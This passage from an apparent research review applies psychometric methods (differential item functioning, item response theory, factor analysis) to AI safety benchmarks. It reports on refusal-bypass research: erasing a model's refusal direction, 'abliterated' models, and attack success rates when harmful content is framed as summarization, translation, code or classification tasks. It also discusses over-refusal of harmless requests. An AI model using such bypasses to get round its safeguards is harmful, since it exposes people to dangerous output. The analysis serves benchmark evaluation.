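With difficulties of 0 and 0.8 and standard errors of 0.25 and 0.30, this gives 0.64/0.1525, or about 4.2, which is just significant. The formula again assumes different test takers in the two languages. The full version tests a and b together, and its statistic must reach 5.99 to be significant. Thissen notes that testing difficulty alone makes sense only if the discriminations are equal, because otherwise the curves cross and the difference between them depends on θ. Lord's original version also treated each test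 taker's θ as known exactly, which made the standard errors too small and the statistic too large.

Comparing every pair of languages in a ten-language benchmark would take 45 comparisons for each prompt. Running that many comparisons produces more false alarms, and correcting for them makes real DIF harder to find. Kaptur and Zhang therefore recommend considering alternatives to pairwise testing. All three tests have versions that compare many groups at once. An analyst can also fit a single IRT model with a separate difficulty for each prompt in each language.

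### Anchors and their circularity

Putting two sets of estimates on a common scale is the hardest part of DIF analysis, though it is only a brief step in Lord's test. θ has no natural zero, so software usually sets each group's average to zero. Briggs gives the example of two groups whose true averages are 0 and 0.5. If an analyst estimates the curves separately, every question appears half a unit harder for the less able group, even though nothing is wrong with any of them.

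Anchor items, which the analyst assumes to be free of DIF, solve this by fixing the scale. Mantel-Haenszel and logistic regression also rely on anchors, though less visibly, because they match on a score that comes from the other items on the test. The reasoning is circular because we need responses from models with equal θ to test a prompt for DIF, but we need prompts already known to be free of DIF to establish that θ is equal.

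The standard response is purification, which Magis and colleagues describe as a repeated process. The analyst tests every item on the assumption that the others are sound, drops the flagged items from the matching score, and tests every item again until two successive rounds flag the same items. This may never happen, so analysts usually set a maximum number of rounds. In 1977, Lord compared Black and White students on the SAT and found significant differences on 46 of 85 questions in the first round. He then recalculated each student's θ from the 32 questions that looked most alike across the groups and still found significant differences on 38 of the 85.

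Purification works best when most items are sound, and it can remove the sound items when they are a minority. For example, a set of models might be exactly as safe in Swahili as in English, but six of the ten prompts used to test them might be one unit harder in Swahili because of their translation. The average shift is 0.6, so an analyst who uses all ten prompts as the anchor concludes that θ is 0.6 lower in Swahili. The six faulty prompts then look 0.4 too hard, and the four sound ones look 0.6 too easy. Because the sound prompts deviate more, purification is likely to remove them first. The remaining six all have the same shift, so the models then appear one unit less safe in Swahili.

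Exam writers probably face less extreme cases, but even for exams the evidence on purification is mixed. Zwick found that it improves detection when most of the DIF runs in one direction but can make detection worse when the DIF is balanced. She recommends it when nothing is known about the pattern. Zwick, Ye and Isham (2013), in *An Investigation of the Efficacy of Criterion Refinement Procedures*, also dispute the common assumption that purification always improves accuracy. More recent methods for estimating the common scale can tolerate a larger share of faulty items, but Thissen reports that one of them began to fail in simulations when half the items were faulty.

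Thissen describes a case in which every item had DIF. Clinical interviewers had rated adolescents and adults on nine criteria for borderline personality disorder. Relative to the average difference between the age groups across all nine, adults scored higher on four criteria, such as emptiness and fear of abandonment, and adolescents scored higher on the other five, such as impulsivity and uncontrolled anger. The average difference did not describe any of the criteria well. It was more useful to conclude that the ratings reflected two tendencies, one that grows between adolescence and adulthood and one that declines.

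When DIF affects every item equally, no statistical method can find it. If each prompt becomes harder by the same amount d in Swahili, the exponent in the two-parameter model contains

a(θ − (b + d)) = a((θ − d) − b)

The left side describes equally safe models facing harder prompts, and the right side describes less safe models facing the same prompts. Both give the same probability for every response, so adding more models or more prompts of the same kind can't show which is correct. A judge that scored every Swahili response too strictly could produce this pattern, and the analysis would show impact and no DIF.

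Only outside information can break the tie. For example, human raters could rescore a sample of the Swahili responses, or experts could choose the anchor before anyone looks at the results. Thissen favors anchors chosen with expert help and describes two studies that used them for psychological scales translated from English into Mandarin. The researchers began with the one item that an expert panel thought best represented the trait, then added items that showed no DIF relative to it. Only one or two items showed DIF on some scales, but almost all did on others, apparently because the trait did not exist in the same form in both cultures.

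### From a flag to its cause

Even if the anchor is sound and the sample is large enough, DIF against Swahili on the phishing prompt can have several causes. The translator may have softened a word that made the criminal purpose obvious, the models may have seen few examples of phishing in Swahili during safety training, or the judge may have misread Swahili refusals as compliance. Any of these could produce an odds ratio of 3.6.

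Briggs points out that an item with DIF may measure a second ability that belongs to the construct, so DIF is not necessarily a flaw in the prompt. For example, if a benchmark is supposed to cover how well models recognize scams in local languages, a prompt that depends on Swahili slang may be measuring what it should. Someone has to read the prompt and the responses to decide. In an overview of DIF research, Zumbo observes that researchers long put more effort into flagging items than into explaining why they differed.

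If an analyst tests 200 DIF-free prompts at the 5% level, about ten will be flagged by chance. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning*, a study from the testing company ACT, warns that when only about 5% of items are flagged, a sizable share of the flags could be false. A stricter threshold would reduce false flags, but the analyst would also miss more items with real DIF.

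These difficulties all arise in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* (Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, 2026), which compared humans and chatbots on the same two exams. One was a 22-question high school chemistry test with 931 students, and the other was a 40-question university entrance exam with more than 4,800 respondents. The researchers ran six chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic 20 times each, for 120 sets of answers. They treated the chatbots as one group and the humans as the other, and matched them on their scores on the remaining questions.

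Logistic regression flagged ten of the chemistry questions. Four were easier for chatbots than for students with the same score, and six were harder. On question 16, which follows a solution through several changes of concentration, 92% of the chatbots' answers and 43% of the students' answers were correct. The percentages were almost exactly reversed on question 6, which involves interpreting diagrams of particles in solution. The chatbots averaged 76% overall and the students 71%, so comparing total scores would not have revealed these differences.

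Mantel-Haenszel flagged the same ten chemistry questions as logistic regression, plus others, but reversed the direction on all ten. It did the same with all ten questions that logistic regression flagged on the entrance exam. A mix-up over which group was which would produce exactly this pattern. Zeinfeld and colleagues treat it as a disagreement between the methods, but two methods that really disagreed would be unlikely to contradict each other 20 times out of 20. The raw scores support the regression. The chatbots were 44 points behind on question 6 and slightly ahead overall, so they can hardly have had an advantage on that question at equal ability. Sign errors are easy to make because conventions vary. For instance, the code from AIMS Foundations puts the two groups in the opposite order from the ETS formula, which flips the sign of delta.

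Zeinfeld and colleagues measured how often each test raised false alarms by replacing the chatbots with randomly chosen students and repeating the analysis 50 times for each exam. They concluded that Mantel-Haenszel was too noisy to use alone. Their counts support a weaker conclusion, since it raised false alarms in 3.4% of tests on the entrance exam and 2.5% in chemistry, both below the nominal 5%. Logistic regression raised no false alarms on the entrance exam and raised them in about 3% of tests in chemistry, nearly all on three questions that correlated little with the rest of the exam. The researchers therefore recommend logistic regression, restricted to questions that correlate reasonably well with the others.

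The randomly chosen students in this check were all different people, so the false alarm rates don't account for the same chatbot taking the test 20 times. Repeated runs of one chatbot probably resemble each other more than the answers of 20 students do, so the 120 sets of answers carry less information than answers from 120 separate test takers would.

Two chemistry experts then tried to explain the flags. They thought chatbots did well on questions governed by formal rules and poorly on those that required reading diagrams, picking up subtle wording or carrying out long calculations. The experts knew which questions the regression had flagged and in which direction, and they did not compare them with the unflagged ones, which may contain just as many diagrams and calculations. For question 14, where the chatbots were at a disadvantage, they cited both the wording and the chain of calculations.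 The calculations are a doubtful explanation, because question 16 also has several steps and the chatbots had the advantage there. A researcher could test the wording explanation by stating the implied information outright, keeping the calculations the same, and checking whether the chatbots' disadvantage shrinks.

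## Whether safety benchmarks measure one construct at all

Multigroup factor analysis and tests for differential item functioning (DIF) both compare models with the same value of a latent trait, θ, so they assume that all the prompts in a benchmark measure that one trait. If refusing to write malware and refusing to reproduce song lyrics are separate tendencies, two models can get the same total score even though one mostly refuses the malware requests and the other mostly refuses the lyrics requests. The total then doesn't measure a single property in any language, so it is unclear what it would mean for the total to be invariant across languages.

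Psychometricians call each separate θ a dimension. One dimension is enough if a model's θ, together with the properties of each prompt, accounts for all the correlations between responses to different prompts. In that case, once we know a model's θ, seeing it fail one malware prompt should not help us predict whether it will fail the next. If it does help, the malware prompts share something that the rest of the benchmark lacks.

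### HarmBench with one dimension and with three

Stewart and colleagues looked for a single dimension, "harmful refusal", in Stanford's HELM Safety leaderboard. Harmful refusal is a model's tendency to decline dangerous or policy-violating requests. Four of the leaderboard's five datasets could plausibly measure it, but three of them have average pass rates of 0.92 to 0.94, which leaves too few differences between models to analyze. They therefore analyzed the fourth, HarmBench, which has a pass rate of 0.67, using 81 models and 398 of its 400 prompts.

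HarmBench contains three kinds of prompt. The 199 standard prompts are direct requests, such as to write a phishing email. The 99 contextual prompts also give the model material to work with. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) quotes one that includes an email and asks for a message that would persuade the email's sender to click on a malware link. The 100 copyright prompts ask for copyrighted text such as song lyrics.

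Stewart and colleagues extended the two-parameter model by giving each language model a separate θ for each kind of prompt. A prompt depends only on the θ for its own kind, and the analysis also estimates how strongly the three θs correlate. To compare this with a single θ, they hid a random fifth of the verdicts, fitted each version to the rest, and checked how much probability it gave to the hidden verdicts. If p is the probability given to what actually happened, the measure is

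log-loss = −(average of ln p)

and lower is better. Someone who knew only the overall pass rate, and predicted a 67% chance of a pass every time, would get a log-loss of 0.63.

| IRT model | Dimensions | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|
| One-parameter | 1 | 0.330 |
| Two-parameter | 1 | 0.470 |
| Three-parameter | 1 | 0.322 |
| One-parameter, by kind of prompt | 3 | 0.263 |
| Two-parameter, by kind of prompt | 3 | 0.258 |
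| Two-parameter, by harm domain | 7 | 0.255 |

The three-parameter model adds a floor, the minimum chance of a safe verdict that even the least safe model has. It is the best of the one-dimensional models, and its log-loss of 0.322 means it typically gave the actual verdict a probability of about 72%. A three-dimensional model raised this to 77% and did better in all five random splits of the data. Using seven dimensions, one for each harm domain such as cybercrime or misinformation, adds almost nothing. Stewart and colleagues conclude that one dimension is too few but don't claim to know the right number.

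The 0.470 figure is suspicious because the published fit statistics imply that the two-parameter model fitted its training data much worse than the one-parameter model did. The one-parameter model is a special case of the two-parameter model, so the two-parameter model should fit at least as well. The worse fit suggests that the software failed to find the best solution. Comparing one-parameter models with each other avoids this problem, and the three-dimensional one still performs better, by 0.263 to 0.330.

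The standard and contextual θs correlate at 0.785, but the copyright θ correlates at only 0.451 with standard and 0.603 with contextual. Copyright was always the most likely to differ, because reproducing lyrics depends so much on what a model memorized. Stewart and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without the copyright prompts. A two-dimensional model again predicted verdicts better than a one-dimensional model in all five splits, but by a smaller margin, with a log-loss of 0.278 against 0.293. The typical probability given to the actual verdict rose only from about 75% to 76%.

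A single θ loses little on average when ranking models on dangerous requests, but it can mislead about particular models. With a correlation of 0.785, the gap between a model's standard and contextual θs has a standard deviation of about 0.66, so roughly one model in eight would be at least one standard deviation safer on one kind of prompt than on the other.

The split between HarmBench's standard and contextual prompts resembles a change in task framing, from asking for something outright to supplying a text and asking for work on it. But the contextual prompts also concern different harms from the standard ones, so the study can't show that framing caused the split. The 81 models aren't independent either, because they come in families with shared training, and the pool sometimes includes the same model twice, with and without extended reasoning. Stewart and colleagues say only that some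 additional structure remains, which may or may not amount to two constructs.

### How a second dimension can look like DIF

The number of dimensions also changes the results of DIF tests. Stewart and colleagues sorted 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models into three bands of θ and compared the two developers' models within each band. When they used a single θ for all of HarmBench, the Mantel-Haenszel test flagged 13 prompts on which models in the same band had different chances of passing depending on their developer. When they used a separate θ for each kind of prompt, the test flagged one. With logistic regression, the number of flagged prompts fell from 17 to two.

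Suppose, for example, that half of a benchmark consists of direct requests and half of copyright prompts, all with a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1, and that each model has a separate θ for each kind. One developer's models have θ = 1 for direct requests and θ = 0 for copyright, and a rival's models have the reverse. Both pass 62% of the benchmark, so an analyst who matches models on total score will treat them as equal. But on every direct request, the first developer's models pass 73% of the time and the rival's pass 50%, an odds ratio of 2.7, which counts as large on the ETS scale. On every copyright prompt, the rival's models have an equally large advantage.

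An analyst with enough models would flag the whole benchmark, although each prompt works the same way for both developers' models. For example, any model with θ = 1 for direct requests passes a direct request 73% of the time, whoever built it. The flags appear because the analyst matched models by total score, and models with the same total differed in their θ for the type of request being tested.

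According to Ackerman and Ma (2025), in *Examining Differential Item Functioning from a Multidimensional IRT Perspective*, differential item functioning requires that some items draw on a second ability and that the groups differ in that ability even among test takers who are equal in the first. Their example is a math test with word problems written at a fourth-grade reading level. Some fourth graders can't read that well, so their scores reflect both reading and math. Among fifth graders who can all read the questions, the same test measures only math. The number of dimensions therefore depends on who takes the test. Similarly, understanding of Swahili might be a separate dimension in a pool with many small models but not in a pool of the largest ones.

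The remedy depends on whether each item reflects a single ability or some items draw on several, a distinction made in *Applying Logistic Regression to Detect Differential Item Functioning in Multidimensional Data*. Stewart and colleagues model HarmBench as having one ability per item, so they could match models within each kind of prompt. Word problems draw on both reading and math, so an analyst would have to match students on both abilities at once.

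If the thirteen prompts were flagged because several dimensions were forced into one score, the problem is the single score. A developer who dropped those prompts to repair the benchmark would then be removing sound ones.

The drop from 13 flags to one does not prove that explanation. If Anthropic had trained its models specifically to refuse cybercrime requests, and this made all 67 of HarmBench's cybercrime prompts easier for them, a θ estimated from those prompts would rise by the same amount. The analyst would then match Anthropic's models with OpenAI models that were just as safe on cybercrime, and would find no DIF despite a real difference between the developers. Stewart and colleagues acknowledge that matching within a domain can absorb such differences. Even with separate θs for the seven harm domains, though, two cybercrime prompts kept their flags under Mantel-Haenszel and four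 did under logistic regression.

The size of the drop also depends on the cutoff. Stewart and colleagues simulated 5,000 sets of responses without DIF and flagged a prompt only if its statistic exceeded the largest value usually found in a simulated set. With a looser cutoff that they set separately for each prompt, Mantel-Haenszel flagged 94 prompts with a single θ and 50 with three, while chance alone would produce about 20. Separate θs seem to explain much of the apparent DIF between the two developers, but probably not all of it.

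### Three factors across eight benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, collecting responses from 192 language models to eight benchmarks. They fitted a separate two-parameter model to each benchmark, which gave every language model eight θs. They then ran a factor analysis on the θs of the 134 language models with complete scores. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%.

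| Factor | Benchmarks | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, Adversarial Humanities Benchmark, OR-Bench-Hard (reversed) | Language models |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | A text-similarity score and a classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | A search for set phrases |

Refusal strictness and truthfulness are almost uncorrelated (0.01), so how readily a model refuses does not help predict whether it will repeat a popular falsehood. Refusal strictness correlates much more strongly with contextual harm (0.65).

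It is uncertain whether contextual harm is a third factor. The comparative fit index rises from 0.88 with two factors to 0.97 with three, and analysts usually want at least 0.95. Another common method keeps only factors that explain more variance than factors in random data of the same size. One version of it supports three factors and another supports two. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also fitted a multidimensional model directly to the individual prompts. BIC, a measure of fit that penalizes extra parameters, was best with two dimensions, but predictions for unseen models kept improving up to four, by smaller and smaller amounts. All of these checks reject a single dimension.

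Evaluating more models would not fully solve the problem, because the analysis has only eight scores for each model. These produce 28 correlations, and fitting a three-factor model uses up 21 of them, which leaves only seven to test it. The contextual harm factor depends mainly on the correlation of 0.58 between its two benchmarks.

That correlation could also come from how the two benchmarks are judged. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only benchmarks in the set whose judge searches for fixed phrases, so a model that refuses in unusual words would do badly on both, however safely it behaves. All three factors match the type of judge. Every benchmark on the refusal factor uses a language model as its judge, and neither benchmark on the truthfulness factor does. This could be a coincidence, but an effect of the judge would help explain why Do-Not-Answer, a set of harmful requests, loads on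 the same factor as a test of popular misconceptions. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe the factor names as summaries of the loadings that have not yet been validated as constructs.

Other evidence suggests that scoring methods can have this much influence. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks of capability and safety. For the benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, they examined what makes two benchmarks rank models alike. Sharing a scoring format had about twice the effect of sharing a concept (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When they classified scoring formats only by whether a language model was the judge, a shared concept no longer predicted agreement. But language model judges are probably concentrated among the refusal benchmarks, so the two effects are hard to separate completely.

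### Caution and the ability to tell harmful from harmless

OR-Bench-Hard consists of harmless requests that look harmful, and a model scores well by answering them. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that its θs correlate negatively with those of HarmBench and SORRY-Bench (−0.67 to −0.77), so models that refuse harmful requests more often also tend to refuse harmless ones more often.

A simple calculation shows what this implies. Let d be how well a model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, and c how readily it refuses anything. Its score on harmful requests then depends on d + c, and its score on harmless requests on d − c. If d and c are independent and count equally in both tests, the correlation between the two scores is

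(variance of d − variance of c) / (variance of d + variance of c)

Correlations of −0.67 to −0.77 imply that caution accounts for about 84–89% of the variation between models, and the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones accounts for the rest. The same reasoning separated response bias from traits in the personality tests. The exact shares depend on the assumptions and would probably differ for harmless requests that are easier than those in OR-Bench-Hard.

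The calculation nonetheless implies that a low attack success rate (ASR) on HarmBench is mainly a sign of a cautious model. Someone who thinks a safe model should also help a nurse with a question about overdoses will not accept caution alone as the construct. Desai and colleagues found the same opposition in their data. Of all the pairs of concepts they examined, the need for separate θs was greatest for responses to a refusal benchmark and an over-refusal benchmark.

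Averaging the two kinds of benchmark hides the trade-off. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues calculated an average correlation of only 0.10 between the θs of their eight benchmarks, so the overall mean does not describe any common property well. For HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard alone, the average correlation was −0.18. Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard scores raised it to 0.78, but the combined score then measured strictness, and a model scored higher for refusing harmless requests.

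### Swapping prompts and scorers

Researchers can separate the effect of a benchmark's prompts from that of its scorer by varying the two independently. The scorer includes the judge model, its instructions and the threshold for calling a response unsafe. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, did this with five benchmarks that all take their harm categories from the usage policies of major AI providers. They tested 13 open-source models on all 25 combinations of prompt set and scorer. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers graded that answer.

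The scorer from the ForbiddenQuestions benchmark rated about 97% of responses to that benchmark's prompts unsafe, while four other scorers rated 45%, 35%, 29% and 12% of the same responses unsafe. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer counts almost any answer as unsafe, whereas the JailbreakBench scorer, which gave the 12% rate, requires specific harmful detail. The two benchmarks are based on similar policies but define an unsafe response very differently.

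Across the models, the unsafe rate had a median standard deviation of 0.155 when the scorer changed and the prompts stayed the same, compared with 0.099 when the prompts changed and the scorer stayed the same. The scorer mattered more for only eight of the 13 models, and the difference was on the border of statistical significance (p = 0.05). Khan and Hadfield-Menell call it suggestive. We can be more confident that both effects are large, because a shift of 10 or 15 percentage points would obscure many of the gaps between models that people care about.

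A harsher scorer is not enough to show a second dimension, because it could lower every model's safe rate without changing their order. In that case, θ could be the same and only the thresholds would differ. Changes in the order of models are more relevant to whether there is a second dimension. The extremes were stable, with Gemma-2-IT always among the three safest models. In the middle, a model fine-tuned for finance moved across nine of the 13 positions, and another finance model and a medical one each moved across six. Some of this movement could be noise, since models with nearly equal rates swap places easily, but nine positions is large enough to suggest that different combinations of prompts and scorers measure different properties of the fine-tuned models.

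### Agreement within and between harm categories

Safety may be too broad to be a construct, and benchmarks may be better at measuring narrower ones such as fraud or privacy. Khan and Hadfield-Menell tested this with a criterion that the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed in 1959 for comparing several traits, each measured by several methods. Measurements of the same trait by different methods should agree (convergent validity), and they should agree more than measurements of different traits do, even when those use the same method (discriminant validity).

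In this application the traits are harm categories and the methods are benchmarks. A model's rank on privacy in one benchmark should resemble its rank on privacy in another benchmark more than its rank on malware in the first. If it resembles the malware rank more, the choice of benchmark has more influence on the score than the category it is supposed to measure. Khan and Hadfield-Menell calculated average rank correlations for ten categories:

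| Harm category | Same category, different benchmarks | Different categories, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud or deception | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 |
| Economic harm | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Illegal activity | 0.778 | 0.804 |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 |
| Financial advice | 0.630 | 0.659 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
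| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

The top four categories pass the criterion and the other six fail. The first seven pass or fail by at most 0.03, which is too small a margin to be meaningful with 13 models. In a sample of that size, a correlation of 0.81 has a 95% interval from roughly 0.47 to 0.94. These results therefore don't show that benchmarks measure economic harm validly and malware invalidly.

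Failing narrowly is not evidence against a single safety construct either. If one general tendency to refuse determined a model's rank in every category, the two columns would be equal, because privacy, malware and fraud would all measure the same thing. The first six categories, with all their correlations around 0.8, come close to this pattern. However, the pool of models may exaggerate it. Three of the 13 models are "abliterated", meaning that someone has removed their tendency to refuse. Two of these were among the four least safe models in every overall ranking that Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared. If they also rank low in most of the separate categories, they raise the correlations in both columns.

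In the last three categories, by contrast, the margins are 0.33 to 0.40, and benchmarks barely agree on which models are safer. Khan and Hadfield-Menell read the prompts on which scorers disagreed most and found many borderline cases, such as questions about how surveillance cameras can reveal private information. Some scorers penalize any substantive explanation, while others penalize only usable instructions. The categories also share only their names, so one benchmark's privacy prompts may concern stalking and another's data breaches. Either difference means that privacy scores from different benchmarks are not interchangeable.

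Desai and colleagues found a similar result with more benchmarks. Capability benchmarks meant to measure the same concept ranked models consistently. Benchmarks of refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content often did not, and some pairs had correlations near or below zero. Desai and colleagues note that low agreement does not necessarily mean the benchmarks are poorly built, because a concept such as bias may have several legitimate parts.

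### The refusal direction inside models

A language model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers, called activations. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reports that in each of 13 open chat models, a direction in these activations controls refusal. Erasing the direction stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse even harmless ones. Because a single direction controls refusal in each model, one might at first expect a single θ.

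Later studies found a more complicated structure. According to *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), regions of up to five dimensions control refusal, and so does any single direction within them. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, calculated a separate direction for each of 11 sets of prompts. Some sets called for refusal on safety grounds, and others because the request was incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. The similarity between two directions, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles, was typically 0.4 to 0.6. Directions for safety refusals were closer to one another than to the rest.

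Yet pushing a model along any of these directions had nearly the same effect. Refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rose together, and the choice of direction mainly changed how the model phrased them. Erasing directions showed more of a difference. Without the safety direction, refusals of harmful requests fell sharply, but the model still declined about 30–50% of the prompts that were incomplete or beyond its abilities. Joad and colleagues conclude that refusals share a common core, along with more specialized features.

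The common core is good evidence that safety refusals share something inside a model. It is weaker evidence that models differ along a single dimension, which is what factor analysis and IRT examine. Two models can have the same kind of refusal mechanism but differ in what triggers it. One may recognize a dangerous chemistry question but miss a scam, and the other the reverse, so their ranking can change with the topic tested.

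Recognizing harm seems to be a separate step from refusing. *Minionese* (2026), a study of multilingual safety, summarizes work by Zhao and colleagues that located harmfulness and refusal in different directions. Under some jailbreaks, a model still represented the request as harmful but did not refuse it. A benchmark that records only the final response doesn't distinguish this from a failure to recognize the harm. The difference could matter for task framing, because a model that translates a bomb recipe may have failed to recognize the harm, or recognized it and treated translation as acceptable.

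The experiments with directions also fit the earlier estimate that models differ mostly in caution. Adding the refusal direction makes a model refuse more requests of every kind, which corresponds to a higher c in that calculation, but it does not make the model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. If a single mechanism underlies the scores on harmful requests, it is probably closer to caution than to safety in a fuller sense.

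### Overlap with general capability

A safety benchmark can also have a dominant dimension that has little to do with safety. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared scores on safety benchmarks with measures of general capability across dozens of chat models and found high correlations for many of the benchmarks. A developer could then report progress on safety by building a more capable model. *Safetywashing* also warns that a low correlation with capability does not make a benchmark good. A benchmark that scored models at random, for example, would have a correlation of about zero.

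Ai2, a nonprofit AI developer, fitted a multidimensional IRT model to the prompt-level results of 100 open-weight models on 16 benchmarks, ten of which measure safety. Ai2 gave the IRT model no benchmark labels, but the model's two main dimensions matched safety and general reasoning. Six benchmarks of harmful requests and jailbreaks, including HarmBench, had correlations of 0.84 to 0.91 in absolute value with the safety dimension and much weaker ones with the reasoning dimension. At least on these six benchmarks, then, scores measure more than capability.

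Other benchmarks did not fit their labels. BBQ, a test of social bias, had a correlation of 0.85 with reasoning and almost none with safety. Desai and colleagues also found that BBQ accuracy ranks models more like reasoning benchmarks do than like other bias benchmarks do. One BBQ question shows why. Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right response is that the question can't be answered. A model might choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

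Safety scores on WMDP, which tests knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber attacks, had a correlation of −0.89 with reasoning. A model scores as safer if it refuses to provide dangerous knowledge or doesn't have it, so weak models look safe.

Scores on a safety benchmark can correlate with capability even when the benchmark measures what it should. More capable models may be better at recognizing disguised harmful requests, and developers with the money to build them may also spend more on safety training. The case against BBQ is stronger because one can see from its questions how poor reasoning produces a failure. To tell whether other benchmarks have the same problem, someone would need to examine their prompts too.

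Ai2's single safety dimension is compatible with the three in HarmBench because, as Ai2 notes, the dimensions depend on the choice of benchmarks. When an analysis includes both math problems and jailbreaks, the largest contrast is between reasoning and safety, and differences between kinds of harmful request are relatively minor. Those differences become visible when the analysis covers only harmful requests. Even in Ai2's data, HarmBench's copyright prompts were much less closely related to safety than its standard and contextual ones. The studies are consistent with a broad tendency to refuse harmful requests and narrower tendencies that also affect scores. All the models Ai2 analyzed were released by March 2025, so the relative influence of broad and narrow tendencies may differ in current models.

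### Safety scores as an index

One could argue that a safety score does not need to measure a single construct. Desai and colleagues mention the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns by adding up ratings of five signs, including heart rate and muscle tone. The signs need not correlate for the total to be useful, because each one matters for the baby's health. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) similarly treats safety benchmarks as tests of different kinds of harm, with no single underlying ability.

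This is a reasonable defense of a total score, but an index has no θ of its own on which to match models, so a fair comparison requires the same parts with the same weights. Suppose a model has a safe rate of 0.90 on dangerous requests and 0.50 on copyright prompts. On an English test with HarmBench's mix, which is a quarter copyright, it scores 0.80. If half of the prompts in the Hindi version concern copyright, the score falls to 0.70 although the model behaves identically in both languages. Using the same mix in both versions prevents this, but each part still has to work the same way in English and Hindi, and an analyst can test that only by scoring the parts separately.

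## Attack success rates in summarization, translation, code and classification

Stewart and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of task framing from that of content in HarmBench. Several studies since 2023 have compared task framings more directly, and the early ones differ on which tasks are least safe.

### Two early studies

Fu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Alignment in NLP Tasks*, collected 6,985 harmful documents on subjects such as tax fraud and bomb-making. They gave the documents to Meta's Llama 2 models with eight prompts, including requests to summarize the text, translate it from English into Chinese, rate its sentiment or correct its capitalization. They counted how often the models did the task instead of refusing.

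Llama 2 summarized documents much more often than it translated them. The 7B version summarized 34.4% of 1,000 documents from an existing safety dataset and translated 7.7%. Of 1,000 documents chosen for their variety of topics, it summarized 31.6% and translated 10.1%. Google's Gemini Pro summarized 28 of 100 documents and translated four.

Fu and colleagues suggest that developers train models to be useful on many ordinary language tasks but concentrate safety training on direct questions. This could explain why a model processes harmful documents at all, but not why Llama 2 refused translation most often, since translation is also a standard task in the usefulness training data.

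Even within a single model, the gap between tasks also depended on how toxic the documents were. Among the 1,000 most toxic documents, Llama 2 7B summarized 17.4% and translated 2.3%, so its odds of complying were about nine times as high for summaries as for translations. Among the 1,000 least toxic, it summarized 39.0% and translated 19.0%, and the odds were 2.7 times as high.

Jan, AlDahoul and colleagues (2024), in *Multitask Mayhem*, reached a different conclusion about translation. They mainly studied how fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task) weakens safety, but they first tested the unmodified models on 205 harmful prompts. These are the attack success rates (ASRs) in percent, with three smaller models that they added below the three main ones:

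| Model | Text generation | Code | Translation | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 12 | 91.8 | 51.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0 | 8 | 14.3 | 23.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 39.2 | 29.4 | 80.4 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 0 | 56.8 | 24.4 | 61.8 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0 | 10 | 61.2 | 23.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0 | 5.8 | 18.4 | 21.8 |

Every model refused every text generation prompt. The attack success rate was highest in translation for GPT-4o-mini and Phi-3-mini, and in classification for the other four models.

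The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Jan and colleagues measured a translation rate of 18.4% for Llama 2 7B, which is within the range of 2.3% to 19.0% that Fu and colleagues found for the same model on different sets of documents. Jan and colleagues used summarization only as a fine-tuning task, with 1,000 harmless scientific papers, and never tested whether models would summarize harmful text. Their results therefore can't confirm or contradict the finding that summarization is the weakest task.

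### Four tasks with four sets of prompts

It is tempting to read across a row of the table and conclude that GPT-4o-mini is perfectly safe when it writes and almost never safe when it translates. But each column has its own prompts: 50 for text generation, 51 for code, 49 for translation and 55 for classification. (A few percentages imply slightly different totals. For example, 51.8% is 29 out of 56 and does not match any whole number out of 55.)

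Jan and colleagues wrote text generation prompts from a list of uses that Meta prohibits and code prompts from a list of common malware attacks. They also drew on two datasets of hate speech and social stereotypes. One translation prompt asks for an English version of an abusive French tweet. One classification prompt requires the model to choose whether men or women are always too sensitive. The type of harm changes along with the task, and sometimes the response format and the language of the material do too.

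Severity probably varies across tasks as well. One text generation prompt is an explicit request for offensive content that mocks cultural traditions with racial stereotypes, which nearly any safety-trained model would recognize as harmful. A forced choice between "men" and "women" is much less blatant, and either answer does much less damage than working ransomware.

Jan and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge and told it to decide whether the model had answered, regardless of whether the answer was correct, complete or legal. Its verdicts matched the majority view of three human raters, who had to decide the same thing, in 92–97% of cases. This is good evidence that the judge could recognize an answer, but not that every answer was a safety failure.

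These ASRs also can't support a factor analysis. Three models are far too few, and adding the other three barely helps. The text generation scores are all zero, so they can't correlate with anything, which leaves one score for each of three tasks. Three scores give six variances and covariances, and a one-factor model has to estimate six parameters (three loadings and three residual variances). The one-factor model would fit almost any data perfectly, so even results from a thousand language models could not test its fit. A test of invariance needs several scores within each task, preferably on the same harmful content.

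### Rankings that change between tasks

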